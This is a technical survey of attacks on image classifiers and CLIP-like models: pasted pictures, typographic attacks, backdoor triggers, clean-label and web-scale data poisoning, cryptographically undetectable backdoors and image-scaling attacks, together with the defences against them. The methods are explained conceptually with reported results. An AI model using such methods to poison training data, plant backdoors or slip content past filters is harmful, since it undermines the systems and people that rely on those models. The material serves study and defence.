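An attacker can also mislead a classifier with ordinary things, such as a photograph of a traffic light or a word on a piece of paper. These changes are large and easy to see, so a guarantee against small perturbations doesn't cover them. Unlike a patch, they don't need a specially designed pattern. The attacker only has to know which thing causes which mistake.

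### Pasting one picture into another

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another so that the classifier makes a mistake. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an ordinary ResNet50, which labels a photograph "bee" with 55% confidence. When the researchers paste in a picture of a traffic light, the network labels the result "fly" with 97% confidence. The edited image contains no fly, although "traffic light" would have been a defensible label.

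The researchers found the traffic light with the help of BigGAN, a neural network that generates ImageNet-like pictures from random numbers. They did not optimise the pixels of a patch directly. They optimised a change to the numbers inside one of the generator's layers, so that the patch would consist of shapes and textures the generator can draw. In other respects, this feature-level attack resembles Brown and colleagues' patch attack, with an added penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The search for a copy/paste attack then has three steps:

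1. Choose two classes, such as "bee" and "fly", and optimise several patches that turn any picture of the first into the second.
2. Look at the patches for anything that resembles a real object. The patches for this pair contained coloured circles.
3. Paste photographs of such objects into pictures of bees, and keep the ones that work.

The generator matters for the second step. Optimising the pixels directly for the same pair produced a patch with only fine texture, which gives a person no idea what to try.

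Finding the weakness requires full knowledge of the network, because the first step needs the gradient, but an attacker who has been told about the weakness can use it without that knowledge. Someone who hears that a traffic light makes the network mistake a bee for a fly needs only a photograph of a traffic light or a real one. Keeping the weights secret therefore no longer helps once the weakness has leaked. An attacker without the weights could also look for such objects on a similar network, but Casper and colleagues tested transfer between networks only for the generated patches, and many of those failed.

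The evidence for the pasted photographs is thin. The researchers tried at most ten natural pictures for the bee attack, and their examples are the six of 50 bee photographs on which it worked best. They describe the method as a proof of concept. The generated patches were tested more thoroughly. The researchers printed the ten most effective of 100 and photographed each beside nine objects. The network's average confidence in the attacker's label was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so a printed patch might work very well on one object and fail on the next.

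According to Casper and colleagues, people outside research had already used this idea, inserting other pictures into pornographic images to get them past automatic filters.

### Automating the search

A person had to interpret the patches and choose the photographs. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed that work with a method called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network describes an image internally. For each pair of classes, the program does the following:

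1. Generate 30 feature-level patches and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the target network, and record its embedding of each.
3. Select the 300 natural pictures whose embeddings are most similar to those of the patches. Leave out any picture for which the target label is among the network's ten most likely answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random places in 50 photographs of the first class, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target label most.

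Comparing embeddings saves a lot of computation. Pasting every natural picture into all 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while pasting only 300 of them takes 15,000.

The target was a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. SNAFUE found working versions of all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks the researchers knew of, along with many new ones. Pasting in cats makes the network label envelopes as cartons, and pasting in young children makes it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training data, which presumably contain many pictures of cats in cartons and children on tricycles. Other errors, such as treating black and white birds as evidence of a killer whale, have no such explanation.

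For a broader test, they attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 pasted pictures. Their success rate is the share of photographs that the network gave the target label with the picture pasted in, minus the share that it gave that label without the picture.

| Pasted pictures | Number | Share that succeeded at least half the time |
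|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures found by SNAFUE, similar classes | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Control: cut from photographs of the target class | Not stated | 10.4% |
| Best SNAFUE picture for each pair of similar classes | 5,000 | About 19% |
| Natural pictures found by SNAFUE, unrelated classes | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The control pieces succeeded more often than SNAFUE's pictures did. This is unsurprising, because a piece cut from the centre of a printer photograph usually shows a printer. An attacker who only wants a certain label would therefore do better to paste in a picture of the object itself, if the scene allows it. SNAFUE is more useful for finding out what the network has wrongly learned.

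The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, because the program chose the final ten pictures by their effect on the same 50 photographs that the researchers used to measure success. The control pieces went through an equally strict selection, so the comparison between 6.9% and 10.4% is still fair. Some of SNAFUE's successes are also hardly errors. For example, its pictures for changing the prediction from hippopotamus to Indian elephant showed African elephants, which had passed the filter in step 3.

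For unrelated classes, the researchers tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine. They chose clothing because it often appears with people, whom a self-driving car must not miss. Only one of 1,000 natural pictures succeeded at least half the time, while the generated patches usually did. The network could therefore be fooled in this way, but natural pictures that resembled the patches in its embedding rarely had the same effect. About 54% of the natural pictures worked on at least one photograph, but that is easy to achieve with 50 photographs per class.

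### Does hardening help against pasted pictures?

Both studies tested their pasted photographs only on ordinary networks. The earlier study also used two ResNet50s that had been made robust to small perturbations, but only to design patches. The results therefore don't show whether the pasted photographs would also make a robust network predict "fly".

Casper and colleagues found that training on their generated attacks helped the network resist them. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, they prepared 1,024 images, half of them attacked, and trained the network to tell the two classes apart. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average. The gain was 60 points for patches, and 32 to 33 points for attacks that altered the scene by changing part of the generator's internal numbers.

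This was an easy test for the defence because the network had to choose between two classes instead of 1,000, and the researchers do not report new attacks optimised against the retrained network. In the infrared study by Hu and colleagues, a retrained model resisted the old patch but failed against a new one. The network retrained here could also fail against a new attack.

Certificates based on masking, such as PatchCleanser's, apply to pasted photographs as well as to optimised patches, because the proof makes no assumption about what the patch shows. However, they only cover patches up to a size the defender chooses in advance. SNAFUE's pictures measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, about 15% of the area, so a certificate for patches covering up to 5% would give no guarantee against them.

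### Words as an attack

Written words can be even more effective, but mainly against models that can recognize text in images. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. It has an image encoder g and a text encoder f, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. To classify a picture x, the user writes a caption S_j for each possible class, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP picks the caption for which the product f(S_j) · g(x) is largest. This is called zero-shot classification because the user doesn't have to train the model on the classes.

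CLIP's image encoder learns to match pictures with their captions. Words in a picture often appear in its caption too, so reading them helps. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested using this to attack it. Goh, Olah and colleagues called the result a typographic attack.

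A handwritten note can be enough to change a classifier's prediction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that CLIP labels an apple as an iPod when a note with the word "iPod" is stuck to it, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appears in the picture. It labels a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs are drawn over the dog. In another example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2% for a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written on it eight times.

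The choice of captions contributes to these errors. CLIP can only return a caption from the list it is given, which usually doesn't include "an apple with a note on it". Early users found that better-worded captions made the errors much less common.

A standard ImageNet classifier has no text encoder, and its training never linked the word "iPod" to the class. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares CLIP and standard classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures with misleading words. The words reduced CLIP's accuracy far more. This weakness came with CLIP's ability to read, which many users want.

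### The attention heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that pass written words on to the final prediction. They studied versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which represents each small square of the picture as a list of numbers, called a token. An additional token, the class token, collects information from the others and becomes the description of the whole picture. It collects this information through attention heads, units that each calculate how much weight to give every square.

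At each layer, the researchers trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object in the picture and the other to identify the misleading word. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was more than 99% accurate.

To find the heads responsible, they printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head looked. A head's score for one picture is

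(attention to squares with text) / (attention to all squares),

and they added up the scores over all the pictures. Most heads had no particular interest in the text, but a few scored far above the average. The researchers then removed heads as follows:

1. Rank all the heads by score, and start with the highest.
2. Stop the head from writing to the class token, and measure accuracy on pictures with and without misleading words.
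3. If accuracy on pictures with misleading words hasn't improved, restore the head and go to the next.
4. If it has improved, keep the head switched off, unless accuracy on ordinary pictures has now fallen by one percentage point or more in total. In that case, restore the head and stop.
5. Stop also after ten heads in a row that bring no improvement.

This switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. On 100 ImageNet classes, misleading words in the pictures reduced the accuracy of one large model, ViT-L, from 79.76% to 51.90%. With the selected heads switched off, the model scored 72.22% on pictures with the misleading words and 79.52% on ordinary pictures. The method recovered almost three-quarters of the lost accuracy and needed no training.

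A second experiment supports the claim that these heads cause the errors. The researchers left the heads on but forced them to give more of their attention to the class token itself and less to the squares. The attack weakened as the class token's share of their attention rose and strengthened as it fell.

The table compares the method with Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that learns an extra token to place before each class name. The first three rows use photographs of objects with real written labels. The model is again ViT-L.

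| Test set | Undefended | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, misleading labels | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Disentangling, misleading labels | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| PAINT, misleading labels | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| ImageNet-100, no attack | 79.76% | 81.70% | 79.52% |
| Food-101, no attack | 90.48% | 89.83% | 89.31% |
| Aircraft, no attack | 36.36% | 32.94% | 34.62% |

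Neither defence is better in every case. The large difference on the second set suggests that they protect against somewhat different things. A user could in principle combine them, since one changes the captions and the other changes the image encoder.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model that doctors might use to recognise skin cancer. Misleading words lowered its accuracy by up to 22.1 percentage points, and removing attention heads restored up to 19.3 points.

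Dyslexify does not test an adaptive attack, on the grounds that typographic attacks are not differentiable and so can't be optimised against the defence. This is unconvincing, because an attacker can try many words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever works best, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations and shifts. The paper's synthetic tests put one wrong label at one random position in each picture, so they measure the damage from a typical attack, and the worst case could be much more harmful.

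Another limitation is that the method protects only the class token. Many systems that answer questions about images also pass the tokens for the individual squares to a language model, and those tokens still contain the words.

### Newer defences

Two defences from 2026 also look for reading heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) splits the output of each head into many separate features and collects the pictures that activate each feature most. These pictures look alike if the feature represents an object, but may have only the writing in common if it represents a word. Their average similarity therefore indicates, without labelled images, whether a head responds mostly to objects or mostly to writing.

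They then shift the attention of the reading heads away from the picture's squares. A refined version does this only when a head is unusually active. Let φ(x) be the strength of the head's contribution for picture x, and μ and σ its mean and standard deviation over pictures without text. The defence suppresses the head if

(φ(x) − μ) / σ > θ,

where θ is a threshold. A picture without writing should then pass through almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 46.9% under attack over five CLIP models and four test sets, with a loss of at most about 1% on ordinary pictures. The threshold gives an attacker who knows the defence an obvious strategy, which is to look for writing that misleads CLIP without making any head exceed it.

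*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a similar intervention to the image encoders of systems that answer questions about pictures. It reports substantial gains in accuracy there too.

All these methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to its captions. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) propose a defence for systems that a user can only query, called *QuISE*. To find out what makes misleading text work, they first edited only the text in 600 attacked pictures and put the same questions to two vision-language models. The models answered 88.92% of the questions correctly before the attack and 57.08% after it. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Edits that removed or changed the text's meaning raised it to 86.57%.

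So the attack depends on what the text means and survives large changes to its pixels.

QuISE exploits this by replacing suspicious words:

1. Ask the model which text in the picture might influence its answer to the question.
2. Make two copies of the picture, and replace that text in each with a different word that has nothing to do with the question or the scene.
3. Put the question to the model again with each copy.
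4. If the two answers agree, use them. Otherwise keep the answer to the original picture.

The last step protects answers to questions that require reading. If someone asks what a street sign says, the two copies produce different answers, and this step keeps the original one.

The researchers tested four models on 8,558 attacked pictures. Depending on the model, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attack caused and turned 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The attacks came from existing collections made without this defence in mind. An attacker who planned for it might choose text that the model fails to report in the first step.

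### CLIP models hardened against small perturbations

CLIP also has adversarially trained versions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes the two main methods, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA adversarially trains the image encoder with captions in place of classes, while the text encoder stays fixed. FARE uses no labels and trains the image encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered picture.

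Both defenses work well against the attacks they train for. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), ordinary CLIP fails completely under ℓ∞ attacks at both perturbation limits tested, while the most strongly hardened versions withstand every targeted attack.

A brief search found no test of these hardened models against typographic attacks, although one may exist. A model that resists small perturbations could still be fooled by written words because they, like patches, can change colour values by far more than the usual limits.

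FARE may even preserve the weakness, because it aims to reproduce CLIP's embedding of unaltered pictures. For a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note, that embedding already matches the wrong caption, so an encoder that copied CLIP perfectly would make the same mistake. Someone could easily check this by running the existing hardened models on the existing test sets.

### Generated images with no original

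The attacks described so far start from a real photograph and add something to it. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Shu, Kushman and Ermon instead generated entirely new images that a person would assign to one class and the classifier to another.

Let G(z, y) be the picture that a generator makes from random numbers z when asked for class y. The attacker searches for a z such that

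f(G(z, y)) ≠ y, although a person would still label G(z, y) as y.

The formula contains no original image or ε, so the attacker can change the pose, lighting and background all at once, as long as the object remains recognisable. The search also lets the attacker steer towards a failure, whereas in Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack the attacker has to wait for one.

Song and colleagues reported that such images could fool classifiers with adversarial training or certificates. As with the Shadow Attack, this doesn't contradict the certificates, but it is evidence that hardened classifiers fail on these inputs. However, Casper and colleagues point out that the early work on generated images mostly used small classifiers and simple datasets such as handwritten digits.

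Unrestricted attacks are also harder to score, because somebody has to look at the pictures to decide what they show.

### Images that divide hardened models

Reznik and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet with the four hardened models mentioned earlier, all trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. They searched for generated images on which two of these models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to judge which model was right.

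For each image they picked two models and gave each a different target class, for example "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. The search minimised

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to their target classes A and B for image x. If both probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the search can't succeed by satisfying only one of the models.

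They used BigGAN again, but without gradients. Two numbers controlled the mixture of the two classes, and 128 random numbers controlled everything else. In each round, the search program drew 22 candidate lists of these 130 numbers, generated a picture from each, computed both models' probabilities for the pictures and moved towards the better candidates. A run ended after at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 pictures. The method works on any classifier that returns probabilities, so hiding the gradients can't block it.

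The final collection had 1,008 images, covering all six pairs of models and eight classes. For each image, ten people had to choose between the two target classes. They largely agreed, and a person's answer matched the majority of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

Each model, on the images made to divide it from another, agreed with people about half the time:

| Model | Agreement with people |
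|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |

Much of this apparent failure follows from the experiment's design. If one model answers "lion" and the other "race car", every person who picks one of these agrees with exactly one model. The two models' rates of agreement therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four models is 50%, however good or bad the models are.

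If one of the four models had responded to these images as people do, people would have sided with it in nearly all its disagreements with the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, that model agreed with people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The real results rule this out for all four models, but they don't measure how far the four as a group are from people.

The images still show that hardened models make errors. When people clearly see a lion, the model that confidently answers "race car" is wrong. People agreed about most of the images, so the search produced hundreds of pictures that fooled a hardened ImageNet model. An attacker targeting one particular model would have to discard about half of them, because the search doesn't control which of the two models is wrong.

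Stronger evidence about hardened models in general comes from 17 others on the RobustBench leaderboard that weren't used to make the images and weren't closely related to the original four. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50%, so the models learned something that people also use. But two of the models agreed with each other no more often, at 67.2%, so they don't simply share one consistent pattern of answers that differs from the human one.

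The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The researchers chose images that hardened models disagreed about, and other hardened models may have trouble with the same features. They did not search for images that people disagree about. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have their own weaknesses, which are hard to find because researchers can't show one person thousands of trial images.

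The study also includes no ordinary classifier, so it can't show whether hardening moves a model closer to human judgement or further from it. Earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that hardening moves it closer. When a hardened model and an ordinary one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the hardened model.

Among the 17 models, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with better agreement with people. With so few models, the test would have missed a weak relationship. Reznik and colleagues stress that their images do not show a failure of the kind of robustness the models were trained for, because the search did not have to stay close to natural photographs.

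## Can an attacker control predictions through the training data, the weights or the preprocessing?

Robust accuracy and certificates describe a finished classifier f and ask whether a small change δ to its input can alter its answer. In a working system, f comes from training on some dataset D, and the picture usually passes through software that resizes it first. The system therefore computes

f_D(s(X)),

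where X is the picture as it arrives, s is the resizing step and f_D is the classifier that training on D produced. The standard threat model takes f_D and s as given. An attacker who can alter the training data or the weights changes f_D itself, and one who knows how s works can choose an X that turns into a different picture.

A certificate still holds for a tampered classifier, but it may certify a wrong answer. Suppose poisoned training data make a network label one photograph of an otter "dog". A certificate for that photograph would guarantee the answer "dog" for every picture close to it. The error would lower ordinary accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

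### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user specifies the network's design and accepts the result if it is accurate on images the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer copies some of the training images, adds a trigger and a wrong label to each copy, and includes the copies in the training data. The network learns the real task along with a hidden rule that gives images with the trigger a wrong label.

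BadNets first tested a trigger made of one bright pixel, placed in a corner that is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. The test covered all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. In every case, at least 99.9% of the test images with the trigger received the attacker's label, while the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

This one-pixel trigger lies far outside the usual ℓ∞ limit for MNIST, but its ℓ2 distance is only 1. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 2 would therefore guarantee that the trigger could not change the prediction on any image the certificate covered, even though a malicious trainer had planted the backdoor. However, most triggers change more than one pixel, and most certificates have a radius smaller than 2.

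The second test used photographs of US traffic signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note. Networks with the backdoor labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. A network with the backdoor also labelled a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence, but this result comes from a single photograph.

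Gu and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, which is true for the yellow square and flower triggers. With the bomb trigger, however, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

Backdoors can also survive when someone adapts a network to a new task. In the BadNets paper, researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. The 25% drop given in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the researchers had strengthened the backdoor's signal inside the network. That version scored 68.3% without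 the trigger and 45.1% with it.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers eliminated adversarial examples, because a neural network is supposed to recognise particular features and respond to them. They did not test this on a hardened network.

### Poisoning with correctly labelled images

BadNets relies on wrong labels, which someone checking the training data could catch. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead used poison images with correct labels. Their attack also does not alter the test image. The attacker picks one target, such as a particular photograph of a fish, and tries to make the trained network classify it as a dog.

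The poisoned training image is a picture of a dog, changed so slightly that people still label it a dog. The attacker chooses the change so that the network's internal description of the picture closely matches its description of the fish picture the attacker wants misclassified. Training the network on the altered picture, labeled as a dog, moves the boundary between the classes so that the network classifies the unaltered fish as a dog.

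Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an Inception v3 network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, and adding one poison image was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen target picture. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, which used different targets, and reduced accuracy on other pictures by only 0.2 percentage points on average. This was an easy case for the attacker, because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 pictures and could fit almost any set of labels. The researchers say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

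A single poisoned image failed when all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were retrained, because retraining changed the early layers so that the network again separated the poisoned image from the target image. With 50 poisoned images, each containing a faint overlay of the target, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the goal was to make the network classify a bird as a dog.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that start training from random weights. They altered correctly labelled images so that their training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the target image with the wrong label. Each training step that fits the altered images then also moves the network towards the wrong answer for the target. Adding the mislabelled target itself to the training set would be simpler, but a person would notice it.

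| Study | Network and data | Training images altered | Size of change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Inception v3, last layer only, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,801 (0.06%) | 2/255 | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Small AlexNet, all layers, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | Includes a 30% overlay of the target | About 60% |
| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 16/255 | 90% |
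| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch, CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 100 cases | 500 (1%) | 8/255 | 45% |
| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch, ImageNet | About 640 (0.05%) | 8/255 | 80% |

All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training pictures, so the attacker altered about half of the class, even though the poisons are a tiny share of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons are a tenth of a class.

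The attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, poisons designed using a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that design but only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Using several kinds of network together to design the poisons raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with pixel values changed by up to 32/255 of their range, to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The wrong label was the model's top answer in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them.

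### Can an attacker reach the training data?

These experiments assume that the poisons get into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examines that assumption for datasets of up to billions of items from the web, which are too large for people to check. Many of these datasets do not exist as one fixed file, for reasons of cost, privacy and law. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, each user has to download the pictures separately, and whoever controls an address can change what it returns.

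The paper introduces two attacks that guarantee malicious examples will appear in such a dataset, and examines whether they are feasible on ten popular datasets. One, called frontrunning, exploits collections that copy web content at a predictable time. An attacker who knows the time can change the content shortly before it is copied, and a moderator may not undo the change until afterwards.

Integrity checks protect against pictures that have changed since the dataset's creators listed them, but they can't help if a picture was already malicious at that point. The researchers supplied these checks for the most widely used download tool. The remedy for frontrunning is to copy pages in a random order or to delay new content until trusted moderators have had time to reverse malicious edits.

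In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their work is strong evidence that an attacker could place images in one, but that is only the first step. The 80% success rate comes from ImageNet, a much smaller dataset with a fixed set of classes, so it can't be applied directly to a model trained on billions of captioned pictures.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

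*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can be impossible in practice for a user who receives a trained network to find a backdoor by testing it. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company can then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

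For a classifier with two labels, −1 and +1, a backdoor consists of a tampered classifier h̃ and a secret key k. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h. As usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A test too slow to run in practice may still find the backdoor.

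The first proof covers a user who can send inputs to the classifier but can't look inside it. It works for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier h̃ checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. For the user, finding even one input on which h̃ differs from the original classifier h would amount to forging a signature.

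This also defeats any robustness test that relies only on queries. For example, Square Attack would give the same robust accuracy for the clean and the tampered classifier, although an attacker with the key could change the prediction for every image. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help either, because nobody can make new ones from them without the key. But the proof doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights and might notice the part that checks signatures.

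The second proof covers a user who has the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. This result is much stronger, but it applies to fewer models. One construction works for random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of randomly chosen functions of the input. It assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which is true if certain well-studied lattice problems are hard. The other works for networks with one hidden layer of random units and assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard. Neither covers a deep image classifier in which every layer is trained in the ordinary way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question.

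The result also limits our ability to certify the robustness of a classifier that someone else trained. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. The tampered classifier would have an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one. Any efficient procedure that certified the robust classifier would therefore wrongly certify the tampered one too.

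Randomised smoothing still works if the user adds the noise and counts the votes, because its guarantee holds even for a classifier with a backdoor. If the trainer delivers a program that the user can't inspect and claims that it does the smoothing internally, the user has to trust the trainer.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing as a way to neutralise backdoors. It works if the user knows how large the attacker's change to an input can be and adds enough noise to counter it. A trainer who expects smoothing can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the noise required to stop it may ruin the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

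The other remedies they consider also have gaps. Further training on clean data may leave the backdoor in place, as the researchers prove for one version of the signature construction. A trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed method, but the user would also need to know that the random numbers were generated honestly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the proof is of little use to a customer who hired the trainer to choose the method.

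### Pictures that change when software resizes them

Most classifiers accept only small pictures of a fixed size, so software has to shrink a typical photograph first. According to *Decamouflage* (2020), Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this step. For example, the attacker can make a picture that shows a sheep at full size but a wolf after it is shrunk.

The attacker adds a change Δ to a source picture S so that

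S + Δ looks like S, and s(S + Δ) looks like T,

where T is the picture that the classifier should receive. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes both conditions, and refers to Quiring and colleagues for an analysis of the cause. The attack is possible because many resizing methods don't use all pixels equally.

For example, the simplest method shrinks a photograph from 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 25 and ignoring the rest. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, 4% of the total, therefore controls the entire small picture. The other 96% still show the sheep, and at normal viewing size the altered pixels look like faint noise at most.

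*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that hardening the classifier doesn't help. After resizing, the classifier receives a clear picture of a wolf and correctly labels it "wolf". A more accurate classifier would produce the attacker's chosen label more reliably. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and its output size, but nothing about the classifier.

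A guarantee against small ℓ∞ changes still holds after this kind of resizing. If no pixel in the large photograph changes by more than four brightness steps, neither does any pixel the software keeps. The guarantee doesn't cover the scaling attack because that attack changes a few pixels by far more.

The known fix is to make every pixel affect the scaled image. Area scaling does this by replacing each block of pixels with its average. In a block of 25, changing one pixel by the full 255 steps moves the average by only about ten, so an attacker who wants the scaled image to show a wolf has to change most of the original photograph, and people will notice. Anti-aliasing, which blurs the picture before shrinking it, has a similar effect.

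*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that the attack almost always works on vulnerable software but is trivial to detect and prevent with little loss of accuracy. At the time, TensorFlow and OpenCV, two of the most widely used libraries, were vulnerable by default. Skimage was safe unless the user turned off anti-aliasing, and Pillow was harder to attack.

An attacker can also use resizing to hide poisoned training images. The trigger appears only when the training software shrinks the images, so a person who inspects them at full size sees nothing wrong. Inspecting the resized images would show the user the network's actual input.

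### Does adversarial training help against poisoning?

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, but it can also make the network more vulnerable to a trigger planted in its training data. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker on correctly labelled training images of one class, then measured how often the sticker made the trained network predict that class for other images. Adversarial training with PGD raised the sticker's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

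The stated poisoning rate is 5% of the training examples. On ImageNet, this probably means 5% of one class, because a class is only about 0.1% of the dataset and couldn't supply 5% of it. The effect also appeared at a stated rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, where the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%.

Certified training did no better. The researchers tested IBP, which, like CROWN-IBP, trains a network with calculated bounds. With 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 81.8% of the time against an ordinary network and 100% of the time against the IBP network. The IBP network's certificates, which covered 25.8% of the test images, remained valid because the sticker changes pixels by more than the certified amount. Unlike the scaling attack, the backdoor has been shown to work against hardened models.

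Weng and colleagues explain the result using Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. An ordinary network can recognise the class from many faint patterns, so it has little need for the sticker. Once hardening stops it from using those patterns, a bold sticker that always appears with the same label becomes a useful replacement. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) thought this was a better way to present the findings than as a general trade-off. The explanation is incomplete, because a fainter trigger that only removes the blue from a small area also worked better on hardened networks. Its success rate rose from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

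Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested more kinds of trigger and training. With a small checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training again made the backdoor more successful at perturbation limits up to 12/255. At 16/255 the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, but the network was only about 70% accurate on ordinary images. They conclude that Weng and colleagues had overlooked the effect of the limit. However, Weng and colleagues' supplement includes a test at 16/255 in which the backdoor still succeeded every time. That test used a larger share of poisoned data, so high limits may help only when few training images are poisoned.

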